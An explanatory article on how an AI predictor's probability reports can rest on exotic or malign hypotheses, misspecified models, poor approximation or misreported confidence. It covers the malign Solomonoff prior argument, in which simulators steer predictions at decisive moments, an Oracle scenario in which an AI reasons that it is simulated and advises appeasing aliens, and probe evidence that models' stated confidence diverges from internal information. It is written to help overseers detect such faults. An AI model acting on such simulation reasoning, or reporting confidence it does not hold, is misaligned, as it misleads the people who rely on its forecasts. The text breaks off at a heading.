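# Detecting when an AI's probability estimates rest on exotic hypotheses or a wrong model

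## How an unusual hypothesis can decide a probability report

Forecasting systems answer questions with probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain or a 2% chance that a borrower defaults. AI systems now do the same for questions asked in ordinary language, on subjects from elections to engineering, and people act on the answers. In what follows, the predictor is the AI system that supplies the probability, and the overseer is the person or other system that decides whether to rely on it.

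An overseer often receives only a number. A predictor could base a 54.8% chance of a dam failing this year on cracks in the spillway, a flood forecast, or a hypothesis about the world that no engineer would take seriously, and the overseer could not tell which from the number. Some predictors also write out their reasoning, but it may not match the computation that produced the number. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) by removing news articles one at a time from the prompt of a small language model built for forecasting. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

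### Hypotheses, weights and the mixture

In Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, a hypothesis is an account of how the data arise that gives a probability to every possible observation. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that it need not describe any mechanism. For example, "This coin lands heads 70% of the time" is a hypothesis, but "This coin lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time" is not, because it covers many accounts with different probabilities.

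Each hypothesis starts with a prior, the share of belief it holds before any data arrive. Its likelihood is the probability it gave to the data that then came in. Multiply prior by likelihood, rescale so that the results for all hypotheses add up to one, and the outcome is the hypothesis's posterior weight. A mixture is a prediction that averages over the hypotheses, counting each by its weight:

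P(A | D) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(A), where wᵢ = πᵢ Pᵢ(D) / Σⱼ πⱼ Pⱼ(D)

A is the event in question and D is the data so far. Hypothesis i has prior πᵢ and likelihood Pᵢ(D), and Pᵢ(A) is the probability it assigns to A given D.

The weights can also be updated after each observation. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a chapter on a theory of prediction that averages over all computable hypotheses, does this by multiplying each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescaling. A hypothesis therefore gains weight only when it predicts better than the mixture. Two hypotheses that have always made the same predictions keep their initial ratio of weights, however many observations are added.

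### A dam and two hypotheses

Suppose a predictor has decades of inspection reports, rainfall figures and water levels for one dam, and considers two hypotheses. Under the ordinary hypothesis, the dam is real, ages normally, and has a 2% chance of failing this year. Under the exotic one, the data come from a simulation whose builders copied the real record up to the present and now want to study what happens after a dam breaks, so the chance of failure is 90%. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about everything up to now, so their likelihoods are equal and the past record cannot favor either. The predictor gives the ordinary hypothesis a weight of 0.4 and the exotic one 0.6.

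| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Chance of failure | Contribution to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 2% | 0.8 points |
| Exotic | 0.6 | 90% | 54.0 points |
| Mixture | 1.0 | | 54.8% |

The overseer reads 54.8%, though neither hypothesis gives that figure, and more than 98% of it comes from the simulation story. Rathmanner and Hutter state that a mixture's probability for an event is always at least any one hypothesis's weight times the probability that hypothesis gives the event. Here the simulation story sets that minimum at 54%. Evidence that made the ordinary hypothesis even more reassuring about the dam, without shifting the weights, could lower the reported probability by at most 0.8 points.

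The exotic hypothesis can matter at weights far below 0.6. At a weight of 5%, the report would be 6.4%, about three times the engineer's figure. At 2.2%, the report would be about 3.9%, and half of that would come from the exotic hypothesis. Estimates for rare events are especially vulnerable because the ordinary hypothesis contributes so little that an exotic one can contribute more even with a small weight.

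An exotic (or anomalous) hypothesis fits past data about as well as the ordinary account, but rests on an unusual story and gives different answers to some questions. A malign hypothesis is an exotic one containing agents who choose its predictions to influence whoever relies on them. The simulation hypothesis is exotic but not malign if the simulation's builders are only curious about floods, and malign if they raise the chance of failure so that somebody drains a real reservoir. The weight of 0.6 is an assumption, and the next section covers the arguments that such hypotheses could gain that much.

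If the dam stands through the year, the update rule multiplies the ordinary hypothesis's weight by 0.98 and the exotic hypothesis's weight by 0.10, so the exotic share drops from 0.6 to about 0.13. But by then the overseer will already have had to decide whether to evacuate the valley.

### Calibration, log loss and the p-value

Three standard measures come up whenever people ask whether a predictor deserves trust.

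A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups forecasts into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, and it is relative to the information they use. A predictor that gave every dam the national failure rate could be perfectly calibrated but useless to the people living below this one. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that when a predictor compresses its evidence into a score, calibration checks alone cannot detect the lost information.

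Log loss scores a single forecast as minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, so confident errors produce large losses. If the dam stands, the loss is 0.79 for the report of 54.8% and 0.02 for the engineer's 2% (using natural logarithms). If the dam fails, the losses are 0.60 and 3.91. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster minimizes expected loss by stating the true probability.

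Sterkenburg derives a guarantee from it. On any sequence of observations, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any one hypothesis in it by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. For the ordinary hypothesis, which starts at 0.4, the limit is 0.92. This is a strong guarantee over a long run of questions but a weak one for a single question about a dam. If the dam stands, that question alone uses up 0.77 of the 0.92, so the guarantee can hold even if the report leads to a needless evacuation.

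A p-value measures how well data fit a model, not how probable the model is. Wasserstein and Lazar's statement for the American Statistical Association, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (2016), informally defines it as the probability, under a specified model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that it tests all the model's assumptions together, so a small p-value doesn't identify which assumption failed. A large p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the model, and they may be just as usual under many others.

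The dam is a clear example of that last problem. Any p-value computed from the past record is the same for the engineer's hypothesis and for the simulation, as are calibration and log loss.

### Four causes of a misleading report

An AI's probability estimate can mislead because an exotic hypothesis has much weight, the model is misspecified, the AI approximates the intended posterior poorly, or it misreports the result. An overseer needs to distinguish these four causes because they call for different repairs, but cannot tell an exotic hypothesis from the more ordinary causes by the number alone.

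When an exotic hypothesis holds much weight, the predictor may have done the arithmetic correctly and used the weights that its prior and data imply. The overseer still gets a number that depends on a hypothesis they might reject if they knew of it. Whether this is an error depends on whether the hypothesis is true, and exotic hypotheses can be true. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two gamblers who watch a roulette ball land on zero abnormally often. One thinks they have been unlucky. The other, who knows people who work at the casino and has heard rumours of corruption, gives more belief to foul play. A rigged wheel is the stranger explanation, but it may be correct. Rathmanner and Hutter also take from Epicurus the rule that one should never discard a theory consistent with the observations. So an overseer who discovers that an exotic hypothesis dominates has learned what the number depends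 on, but has not yet shown that it is wrong. The remaining dispute is about priors, and in the dam's case the record cannot settle it.

A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose the real danger to the dam is blasting at a new quarry, which neither hypothesis includes. The weights still add up to one, and the report looks as precise as before. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews how, under fairly general conditions, belief concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth as data accumulate. The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest average extra log loss when used in place of the true process. More data generally does not fix misspecification. It usually does reduce the effect of a bad prior, though not for the dam, because its two hypotheses fit the record identically.

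Jewson's review describes two further consequences that matter for dam failures, which are extreme events. The posterior's stated uncertainty no longer has its usual guarantee, so an interval labelled 95% may contain the best-fitting value much less often than that. Log loss also grows without limit as the probability assigned to an observed event approaches zero, so a single outlying record, or a slight change in how the model treats extremes, can change the conclusions greatly.

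A poor approximation is a failure of computation. The exact posterior of a large model often can't be computed, and Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximate posterior recalibration* that approximations can give intervals that are too narrow. In the two-hypothesis case, a search that got stuck on the simulation hypothesis would give 90%, and one that missed that hypothesis would give 2%. The 2% is further from the intended 54.8%, but most overseers would find it sensible.

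Statisticians can look for this fault by repeatedly drawing an answer from the prior, simulating data from that answer, and computing a posterior from the data. They then check where the true answers fall within the computed posteriors. Cai and colleagues deliberately shrank a correct posterior to a third of its proper width. The check exposed the fault, and their correction widened the intervals by a factor close to three. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), which introduced the procedure under that name, states that it checks only the computation and gives no assurance that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. A predictor could therefore pass even if its model were misspecified.

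Misreporting is a gap between the probability a system states and what it believes. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to estimate whether each forecast would prove correct. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's own stated probabilities. Answers the model put at 93% were right 70% of the time. One explanation, from Kumaran (2026) in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, is that stated confidence reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as a lossy channel from internal confidence. Because Sarfati and colleagues trained the probe on outcomes, it shows that the network held information its forecasts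 did not use, but does not necessarily show that the network believed something other than what it stated.

There is also contrary evidence from stronger models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social-science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then tried to explain all of a model's answers about a case with a single inferred degree of belief. This worked well for highly capable models and much worse for less capable ones. For the highly capable models, the inferred belief ranked pairs correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time on held-out answers, and stated probabilities measured it fairly well.

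Misreporting is therefore probably a smaller problem in frontier models than results from small models suggest. However, the design would miss a system that distorted all its answers in the same direction, because those answers would still look consistent.

### Whether a neural network contains a mixture

The mixture formula describes an idealised predictor. A neural network computes its answers through layers of arithmetic on learned parameters, and it need not contain a list of weighted hypotheses. Treating the network as a mixture is therefore an interpretation that researchers have to test.

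Good answers do not show that a model reached them by Bayesian reasoning. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues set four increasingly demanding requirements: the model acts as a Bayesian would, it represents the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, those beliefs causally affect what it does, and it computes its choices from them in the prescribed way. They applied these requirements to a language model trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian flight recommender. The model chose the ideal recommender's flight 84% of the time, and a probe could read approximate beliefs from its middle layers, but there was only partial evidence that it used those beliefs.

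Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, come closer to finding something like posterior weights. They fed six openly available models long strings of letters from 40 artificial processes, each of which moves between a few hidden states. Simple linear readouts of the models' activity recovered the correct posterior over those states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers overwrote that part of the activity with an unrelated belief, the models' predictions got substantially worse. This is good evidence that a network can represent a posterior and use it. The setting is narrow, however, because the team chose processes that the models already predicted well, and the posterior ranges over a few states of a toy process rather than over rival accounts of where the data come from.

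*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes (2026)* discusses a result that an ideal predictor, trained on a mixture of simple processes, performs Bayesian inference as it reads its prompt. The result holds under specified assumptions and does not extend to arbitrary prompts in natural language. The section on updating covers the separate question of whether language models' answers at least change with new evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

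None of these experiments measured how much weight a model puts on anything like a simulation story. In the dam example, an overseer can read the 0.6 from the table. With a real network, the overseer would first have to establish that some internal quantity plays the same role, and without that could work only from the model's answers.

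## Why exotic hypotheses or wrong models might dominate

The dam example gave the simulation story a weight of 0.6 without any argument. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that such stories could hold a large share of the weight under one well-known prior. His argument concerns an idealized predictor that no one can build, and people who have studied the argument closely disagree about whether it succeeds. The case for worrying about misspecification is much stronger, because statisticians have produced the failure in simple experiments.

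### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff induction treats hypotheses as computer programs that print streams of data. The Solomonoff prior gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string of observations x is a sum over programs:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next observation, the predictor drops every program whose output disagrees with the data so far. For each possible next observation, it then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that output it, and compares the totals. All the remaining programs fit the data perfectly, so their weights differ only because their lengths do. A hypothesis that gives the dam a 2% chance of failing corresponds to a family of these programs, and the ones that go on to output a failure make up 2% of the family's total weight.

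The programs may be thousands or millions of bits long, but a difference of a few bits has a large effect on their weights. A ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 in favor of the simulation corresponds to a description only 0.6 bits shorter than the ordinary one. If the simulation's description were instead 5.5 bits longer than the ordinary one, the simulation would still hold 2.2% of the weight, enough to account for half of the reported chance of failure.

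The prior does not depend on a program's running time, so a program that runs for longer than the age of the universe can outweigh one that finishes in a second if its code is shorter.

### How agents could gain weight

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) presents Christiano's argument in full. It starts from the observation that the shortest program for a task may work indirectly. For example, Python has a command that runs quoted text as code. In a version of Python where programmers had to type every character outside quotation marks ten times, the shortest way to write almost any program would be to type that one command this way and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. If this version had a safety property that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass it.

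Suppose the predictor has to predict what a person will type next. Xu lists four kinds of program that could do this: one that simulates the person and their surroundings, one that simulates the whole Earth, one that simulates the entire universe from its beginning, and one that simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Simulating the entire universe probably takes a shorter program than simulating the Earth, because the universe's initial conditions are simpler. But the program must also specify where in the universe to find this person's typing, and that part could be very long. A program that simulates a different universe could be shorter still, if that universe has simple laws and its inhabitants, rather than the program, locate the person.

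The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some very short programs run lawful universes in which agents with preferences evolve.
2. Some of these agents work out their own physics, see that it is simple, and conclude that their universe has noticeable weight in the Solomonoff prior.
3. They look for observers in other universes who are about to use the prior for an important decision, and simulate them.
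4. They write each observer's data at a place in their own universe that a short program could read out. A program that reads that place predicts the observer's data correctly and keeps its weight.
5. At the decisive moment, they write a continuation that suits their own aims, and the observer's prediction shifts accordingly.

In the dam example, the agents would reproduce decades of inspection reports exactly, then show a failure in the year when the overseer must decide whether to drain the reservoir.

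According to Xu, a program that predicts well and then goes wrong need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because it contains no extra code for the switch. The program specifies a universe, and agents who evolved there choose to make the switch. The rarer that choice is, the less weight the hypothesis gets. If only one civilization in a thousand would make it, the weight falls a thousandfold, which is equivalent to adding about 10 bits to the program's length.

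### Which description is shorter

Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, to estimate how long a program must be to simulate a universe with agents. Programmers have written the game in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life and 2 for a rule for choosing which cell to read. The total is perhaps 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000.

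Xu compares this with the information needed to single out one important decision made with one version of the prior, which Xu estimates at a megabyte or more. A universe with agents would then take up at most a thousandth of the whole description. Both figures are guesses, and they show only that the agents account for a small share of the total length. The posterior weights depend instead on the difference in length between the simulated and the direct account.

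In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) quotes a direct comparison by Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory. Dai assumes that both universes have the same laws of physics. K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b.

| Part of the description | Direct account | Simulated account |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | K(laws) | K(laws) |
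| Starting conditions | K(our start \| laws) | K(simulators' start \| laws) |
| Pointer | K(our planet \| laws, our start) | K(one simulation \| laws, simulators' start) |

The laws cancel out, so if the other parts are also about equally long, one simulation gets about as much weight as the real planet. Dai supposes that the simulators run a trillion simulations, which together would outweigh the real planet by a trillion to one, or about 40 bits.

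Dai adds that the simulators could end each simulation soon after intervening, then start a new one from the latest untouched record. In the two-hypothesis example, a year without a failure cut the simulation's share from 0.6 to 0.13. Simulators who kept restarting would avoid most of that loss. Wyeth answers that each hypothesis must also specify when the intervention happens. Fewer than 2^k moments have descriptions shorter than k bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes, though very slowly. Wyeth accepts that the predictor could be affected for many years, particularly around important decisions.

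Xu argues that the simulators gain a similar advantage by being selective. They can ignore universes where nobody uses the prior, or where people use a version that gives the simulators little weight. Xu guesses that people use a favorable version in between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on the important decisions in those universes, the simulators would gain 30 to 40 bits.

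An advantage of that size would be decisive if the descriptions were otherwise close in length. But none of these estimates is accurate to within 40 bits for either description, so we can't use them to tell which is shorter.

### A predictor that leaves itself out of the world

Wyeth had long rejected the argument because singling out one predictor on one planet takes many bits, and the simulated account seemed to need that same information plus a description of an extra universe. Wyeth changed position after seeing how the simulated account could supply much of that information without additional bits.

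Solomonoff induction does not model the predictor as part of the world, so under its prior the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. The direct account must therefore use bits to point to a sensor on a machine on an inhabited planet. The simulated account gets most of that information from the simulators' motives, since they would care only about influencing decision makers. It is shorter only if the simulators' physics takes fewer bits than the part of the pointer it replaces. Wyeth is unsure but thinks that this part of the pointer cannot take many more bits than the physics, so the simulated account should not be much shorter, if it is shorter at all. Intelligent life fills the simulators' universe, so once its physics is described, "intelligence" would take few bits to specify, and so would our planet.

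Anything that makes predictions about a dam must be a physical system in a world with dams, and a human engineer would not find this surprising. Under the prior, however, this fact is a coincidence, and the simulation hypothesis gains weight by explaining it. Wyeth compares this to arguing that a thinking creator must have wanted a thinking being to exist, because being one is so unlikely. On this account, some of the exotic hypothesis's weight comes from a defect in the prior, and a predictor that modeled itself as part of the world might not assign that weight.

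### Obstacles

Wyeth still doubts that the argument works, because it makes many demands on the simulators' universe and on ours:

- The simulators' universe must be simple to compute.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program had to specify intelligence directly, it would be simpler to point straight at our predictor.
- Life must probably evolve fairly early, because pointing to a very late time could take many bits.
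- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They need a large amount of computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with rival simulators, whom they may be unable to predict.
- Our universe must be computable, and preferably simple.
- Our predictor must be able to reason about the simulators, at least approximately.

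A condition like these would defeat the argument if it could never hold, but if it holds in some universes, it only reduces the simulators' weight. For example, eight independent conditions that were each true in a tenth of universes would reduce that weight by about 27 bits in total, which is less than the advantage that Xu or Dai estimates.

Uncomputability might be a condition of that kind. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) points out that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior. Strictly speaking, beings inside a program therefore can't use the prior or simulate anyone who does. One possible reply is that they could simulate our world up to the moment someone first consults the prior, then write out the data known by then along with their preferred continuation. They wouldn't need to compute the prior to do this, but they would still have to guess that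 someone was about to use it.

The simulators also cannot observe which part of their universe the program reads out. Xu expects them to find the places with the shortest descriptions and concentrate on those. If their guesses about the location were no better than chance, the simulators would have little control over anyone's predictions.

Rival simulators might also push in opposite directions and cancel out. Xu answers that weight falls exponentially with length, so a single simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior. Even a hundred equally strong civilizations could share the influence, each intervening 1% of the time.

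Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

### A version without Solomonoff induction

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that the argument does not need Solomonoff induction. In Matolcsi's story, people in conflict with an alien civilization consult an Oracle, an AI that honestly predicts observable outcomes. They ask how likely their president is to approve of their decision ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in to the aliens' demands.

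Ordinary reasoning favors war, which the humans would almost certainly win. But the Oracle also considers where its observations come from. Civilizations might run millions of simulations of such pivotal moments, and the kind that takes the least computation would contain only the Oracle and its inputs. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in one of these simulations.

The Oracle then considers why anyone would run such a simulation, and decides that the most likely purpose is to influence Oracles in unsimulated worlds. It estimates that more civilizations share the aliens' values than share human values. Simulators would therefore tend to reward advice that helps the aliens, by showing the Oracle an approving president after a concession and a disapproving one after a war. So the Oracle reports that giving in is more likely to win approval.

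Unlike Christiano's version, which relies on the length of programs, this one relies on the number of simulations. Matolcsi treats the Solomonoff prior as one way to weigh observers in an infinite universe, where simply counting them doesn't work. Under that prior, a single simulation at an easily described place could have as much weight as millions of others.

The change removes the dispute over bits, but the argument now assumes that civilizations run enough of these simulations and that the Oracle reasons as if it were equally likely to be any of the observers who share its data. Someone who rejects either assumption can reject the conclusion without taking a view on program length.

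### Whether the predictor is under attack

Before changing position, Wyeth held that nobody was attacking the predictor, and that if a sound method of inference implies the predictor is probably in a simulation, people should take that conclusion seriously too. On this view, the 54.8% chance of the dam failing is right, and an overseer who finds it absurd needs to think harder about simulations. Wyeth's point about the predictor's place in the world answers this argument for Solomonoff induction, where part of the weight on simulations comes from a mistake, but not for a predictor without that defect.

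Matolcsi gives two reasons why even a correct report could mislead. The first is that the AI and the people relying on it are in different positions. In the story, a farmer whose land goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an Oracle. This gives the farmer a good reason to doubt the simulation story, but not the Oracle, which might be in a simulation that includes nothing of the farmer except that one sentence.

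The other reason is that a probability leaves out how much the decision matters under each hypothesis. Suppose a decision about the dam matters a thousand times as much if the dam is real than if it is simulated. Weighting the two hypotheses by both importance and probability reduces the effective chance of failure from 54.8% to about 2.1%, close to the engineer's figure. Matolcsi reports a decent chance of being in a short simulation that will soon end with a thank-you message in the sky but, by the same reasoning, declines to bet $100 on it. The weighting depends on a moral judgment about how much simulated lives and events count. An overseer can apply it only if the predictor reports the two hypotheses separately.

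In the discussion below Wyeth's essay, commenters disagree about whether a predictor could protect itself by refusing to act on such beliefs. One argues that simulators would have no reason to target an agent that would never comply. Another replies that malign hypotheses look to the agent like any other belief about the world, and that it cannot choose actions without relying on its beliefs. An overseer has more freedom than the predictor because it can decline to use a report. But to do so selectively, it must first find out that the report came from a simulation hypothesis.

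### Computable predictors and trained networks

Any real system can only approximate Solomonoff induction. Another commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests considering only programs below a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. This makes the predictor computable and preserves a version of the log-loss guarantee described earlier, which limits the predictor's extra loss to about the length in bits of the program it is compared with.

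As a reply points out, such a time limit would exclude our own universe as a hypothesis because simulating it takes so much computation. It would exclude most universes full of simulators for the same reason. The same discussion raises the worry that the search would instead find a compact program that does its own induction and has its own goals. The guarantee would not prevent this. A predictor that gives 99.9% to the wrong answer loses about 10 bits, so a guarantee of 1,000 bits allows about a hundred such errors and does not limit when they occur.

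Xu also considers a speed prior, which penalizes a program for its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Simulating a universe for 10^60 steps would add about 200 bits to the penalty, more than the advantages estimated above. A full simulation of our own universe would incur a similar penalty, so the speed prior might favor programs that don't simulate a universe. Xu notes an argument by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, that even very fast programs may be malign, because they can run slower programs.

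The choice of programming language also matters more for real systems. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that versions of the prior built on different languages converge as data accumulate, but argues that computable approximations do not always converge. If an exotic hypothesis is short in the language a practical system uses, more data may not remove the advantage this gives it.

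Trained neural networks have no explicit prior over programs, but their architecture and training favor some ways of extending the data over others. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano calls this implicit prior "wrong". It makes networks need more data and generalize in ways people would not endorse, and he considers it an alignment problem.

No network can run a universe until civilizations appear in it, but a capable network could reason about such civilizations in the abstract, as Matolcsi's Oracle does. According to a review published with Xu's essay, a predictor is vulnerable when it combines a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and enough reasoning power to estimate which civilizations would run simulations. By this account, the threat could extend to neural networks and speed priors.

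Language models can already discuss simulation arguments, but that does not show that such arguments affect their forecasts. Matolcsi doubts that any of this will have practical consequences in the near or medium future. Simulators literally running inside the predictor are a remote possibility for systems like today's. It is more plausible that an argument would convince a capable predictor of a simulation hypothesis.

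### When every hypothesis is false

Misspecification requires no agents and no unusual prior, and it is the normal situation in applied statistics. Belief then usually settles on the closest hypothesis, as Jewson's review explained. The measure of closeness, the average extra log loss, is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)], summed over all outcomes y

P is the true process and Q is the hypothesis. The divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

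Grünwald and van Ommen's 2014 technical report, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, gives a simple example. A predictor considers only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. If the true chance is 60%, the 80% coin is closer (a divergence of 0.10 versus 0.38, in natural logarithms), so the predictor eventually settles on it and keeps overstating the chance of heads by 20 points. This takes longer than it would with a correct model. After 50 flips, the 20% coin is still ahead about one time in ten, compared with about 2 times in 100,000 when the 80% coin is the true one.

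If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, but the predictor will usually become very confident in one of them. Each head beyond the number of tails multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% coin by four, so 210 heads in 400 flips, which is 20 more heads than tails, gives odds of about a trillion to one. A fair coin produces an imbalance at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

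Even the hypothesis that is closest to the truth overall can give a poor answer to a particular question, because the divergence averages over all outcomes and common ones dominate the average. Suppose the true daily chance of an extreme flood at the dam is 1 in 10,000. Model A describes ordinary days perfectly but assigns the flood a chance of 1 in a million. Model B assigns the flood the correct chance but describes ordinary days slightly less well, which raises its average log loss by 0.001 per day. Model A's error about floods raises its average log loss by only about 0.00036 per day, so Model A is closer to the truth. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the expected log odds correspond to roughly 600 to 1 in its favor. The overseer would then be relying on a model that understates the chance of a flood by a factor of 100.

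### A regression that gets worse with a wrong model

Belief can also go a long time without settling on the closest hypothesis, even when that hypothesis would answer the question well. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) demonstrated this with linear regression, one of the most widely used methods in statistics.

The task was to predict a number Y from up to 50 input variables. The predictor averaged over models that used none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumed that Y was a weighted sum of the inputs that model used, plus random noise of constant variance. Y was actually 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise.

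In the correct-model version, the noise had a constant variance of 1/40, as the models assumed. In the wrong-model version, a fair coin decided whether each data point was "easy", with all the inputs and Y exactly zero, or followed the usual rule with a noise variance of 1/20. The average variance was still 1/40, and the models were wrong only in assuming constant variance. The closest hypothesis used the right four inputs with the right weights, and the average error it implied was correct. If belief had settled on that hypothesis, the predictor would have performed well.

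Standard Bayesian averaging did very well with the correct model and badly with the wrong one. In the wrong-model runs, it favored models with too many inputs and underestimated its errors. The technical report notes that its expected squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until it had around 100 data points. It recovered with much more data, but far more slowly when the researchers raised the number of available inputs from 50 to 100. That change made almost no difference with the correct model.

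The failure arose because every hypothesis had to use the same noise variance everywhere, but a mixture of them did not. At the easy points, where all the inputs were zero, the input weights had no effect, so the hypotheses nearly agreed and the mixture's predictions were narrow and confident. Elsewhere the hypotheses disagreed, so its predictions were wider. This pattern resembled the true noise more closely than any single hypothesis could, and half the data lay at the easy points. A collection of bad hypotheses therefore had a lower log loss than the best single one and kept its posterior weight. Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression, and it can occur only when a mixture of hypotheses can be closer to the truth than any hypothesis on the list.

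The predictor did not have a low squared error despite its low log loss. In this model, a single hypothesis that does well on one measure also does well on the other, but this does not hold for mixtures of hypotheses. Someone who monitored only the log loss would have missed that the predictor's estimates of Y were poor.

### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair raises each likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior:

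posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

A learning rate η of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and a rate of 0 means the predictor never learns. A rate in between makes every observation count for less. For a small enough η, the slowed posterior is mathematically the same as an ordinary posterior for a different model in which the closest hypothesis is exactly true. The standard guarantees for correct models then apply, so the posterior concentrates on that hypothesis, although learning is slower by a constant factor.

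The right value of η depends on the unknown truth, so the researchers' SafeBayes method estimates it from the data. It tries rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and adds up the expected log loss of predicting the next point with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then chooses the rate with the lowest total. Using single hypotheses removes the reward for hypercompression. When the researchers instead scored the rates by the log loss of the whole mixture, as a standard Bayesian method would, the chosen rate stayed close to 1 and the failure remained.

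SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard averaging when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. It needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy with the wrong model as with the correct one, which is expected because half the points in the wrong-model runs carried almost no information. In a related experiment with polynomial curves and 100 points, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4.

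There is good evidence that this failure can occur in ordinary statistical practice, but not of how common it is. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their wrong-model setup "evilly". The effect still survived many changes to the priors and inputs, though it was smaller when the easy points had a little noise of their own. They also cite later work in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed standard averaging on several real data sets.

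A lower learning rate does not fix every kind of misspecification, as Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material. With the fair coin that landed heads 210 times in 400, a rate of 0.4 would reduce the odds from a trillion to one to about 65,000 to one, still in favor of a badly wrong hypothesis. A lower rate would not add the fair coin to the list of hypotheses, or the quarry blasting to a model of the dam.

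### What each cause leaves in the data

Misspecification is often visible in past data. In one wrong-model run, after about 90 points, the mixture's total log loss was more than 30 units lower than that of the best single hypothesis. If the model and prior had been right, the probability of such a lead would have been below e^(−30), less than one in ten trillion. The researchers knew which hypothesis was best because they had built the experiment. An analyst with real data would not know this, but even a simple plot would have shown half of the points exactly at zero. The section on comparing simulated with real data covers general tests for such mismatches.

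An exotic hypothesis that copies the ordinary one leaves no such evidence, as the dam example showed. Changing the learning rate doesn't change their relative weights either, because their likelihoods are equal and stay equal when raised to any power.

An exotic hypothesis can also gain weight because the ordinary model is misspecified. Suppose the engineer's model of the dam is slightly wrong about rainfall, which adds an average of 0.001 per day to its log loss, while the simulators reproduce the true weather patterns. After 10,000 days, the expected log odds would have shifted by 10, a factor of about 22,000 in favor of the simulation. A learning rate of 0.4 would reduce that factor to about 55, and correcting the rainfall model would remove the advantage. An overseer who finds a large weight on a simulation hypothesis therefore has reason to check the ordinary model for errors before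 blaming the prior.

Some misspecification leaves no evidence in past data either. If blasting at the quarry began five years ago, the dam's instrument readings may already differ from what the engineer's model predicts. But if blasting starts next month, no test of existing data can reveal that the model omits this hazard.

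## Checking that answers to related questions agree

An overseer can find some faults in a predictor's answers without any further data, simply by asking more questions. If the predictor gives a 55% chance that the dam will fail this year and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one answer is wrong, and the overseer knows this before the year ends. Probabilities are coherent if together they obey the laws of probability. A consistency check tests for this in three steps:

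1. Write a group of questions with known logical links between them.
2. Put each question to the predictor in a separate session, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another.
3. Calculate how far the answers are from a coherent set.

None of these steps requires knowing the outcome, so the method works as well for a question about 2040 as for one about next week.

### The rules
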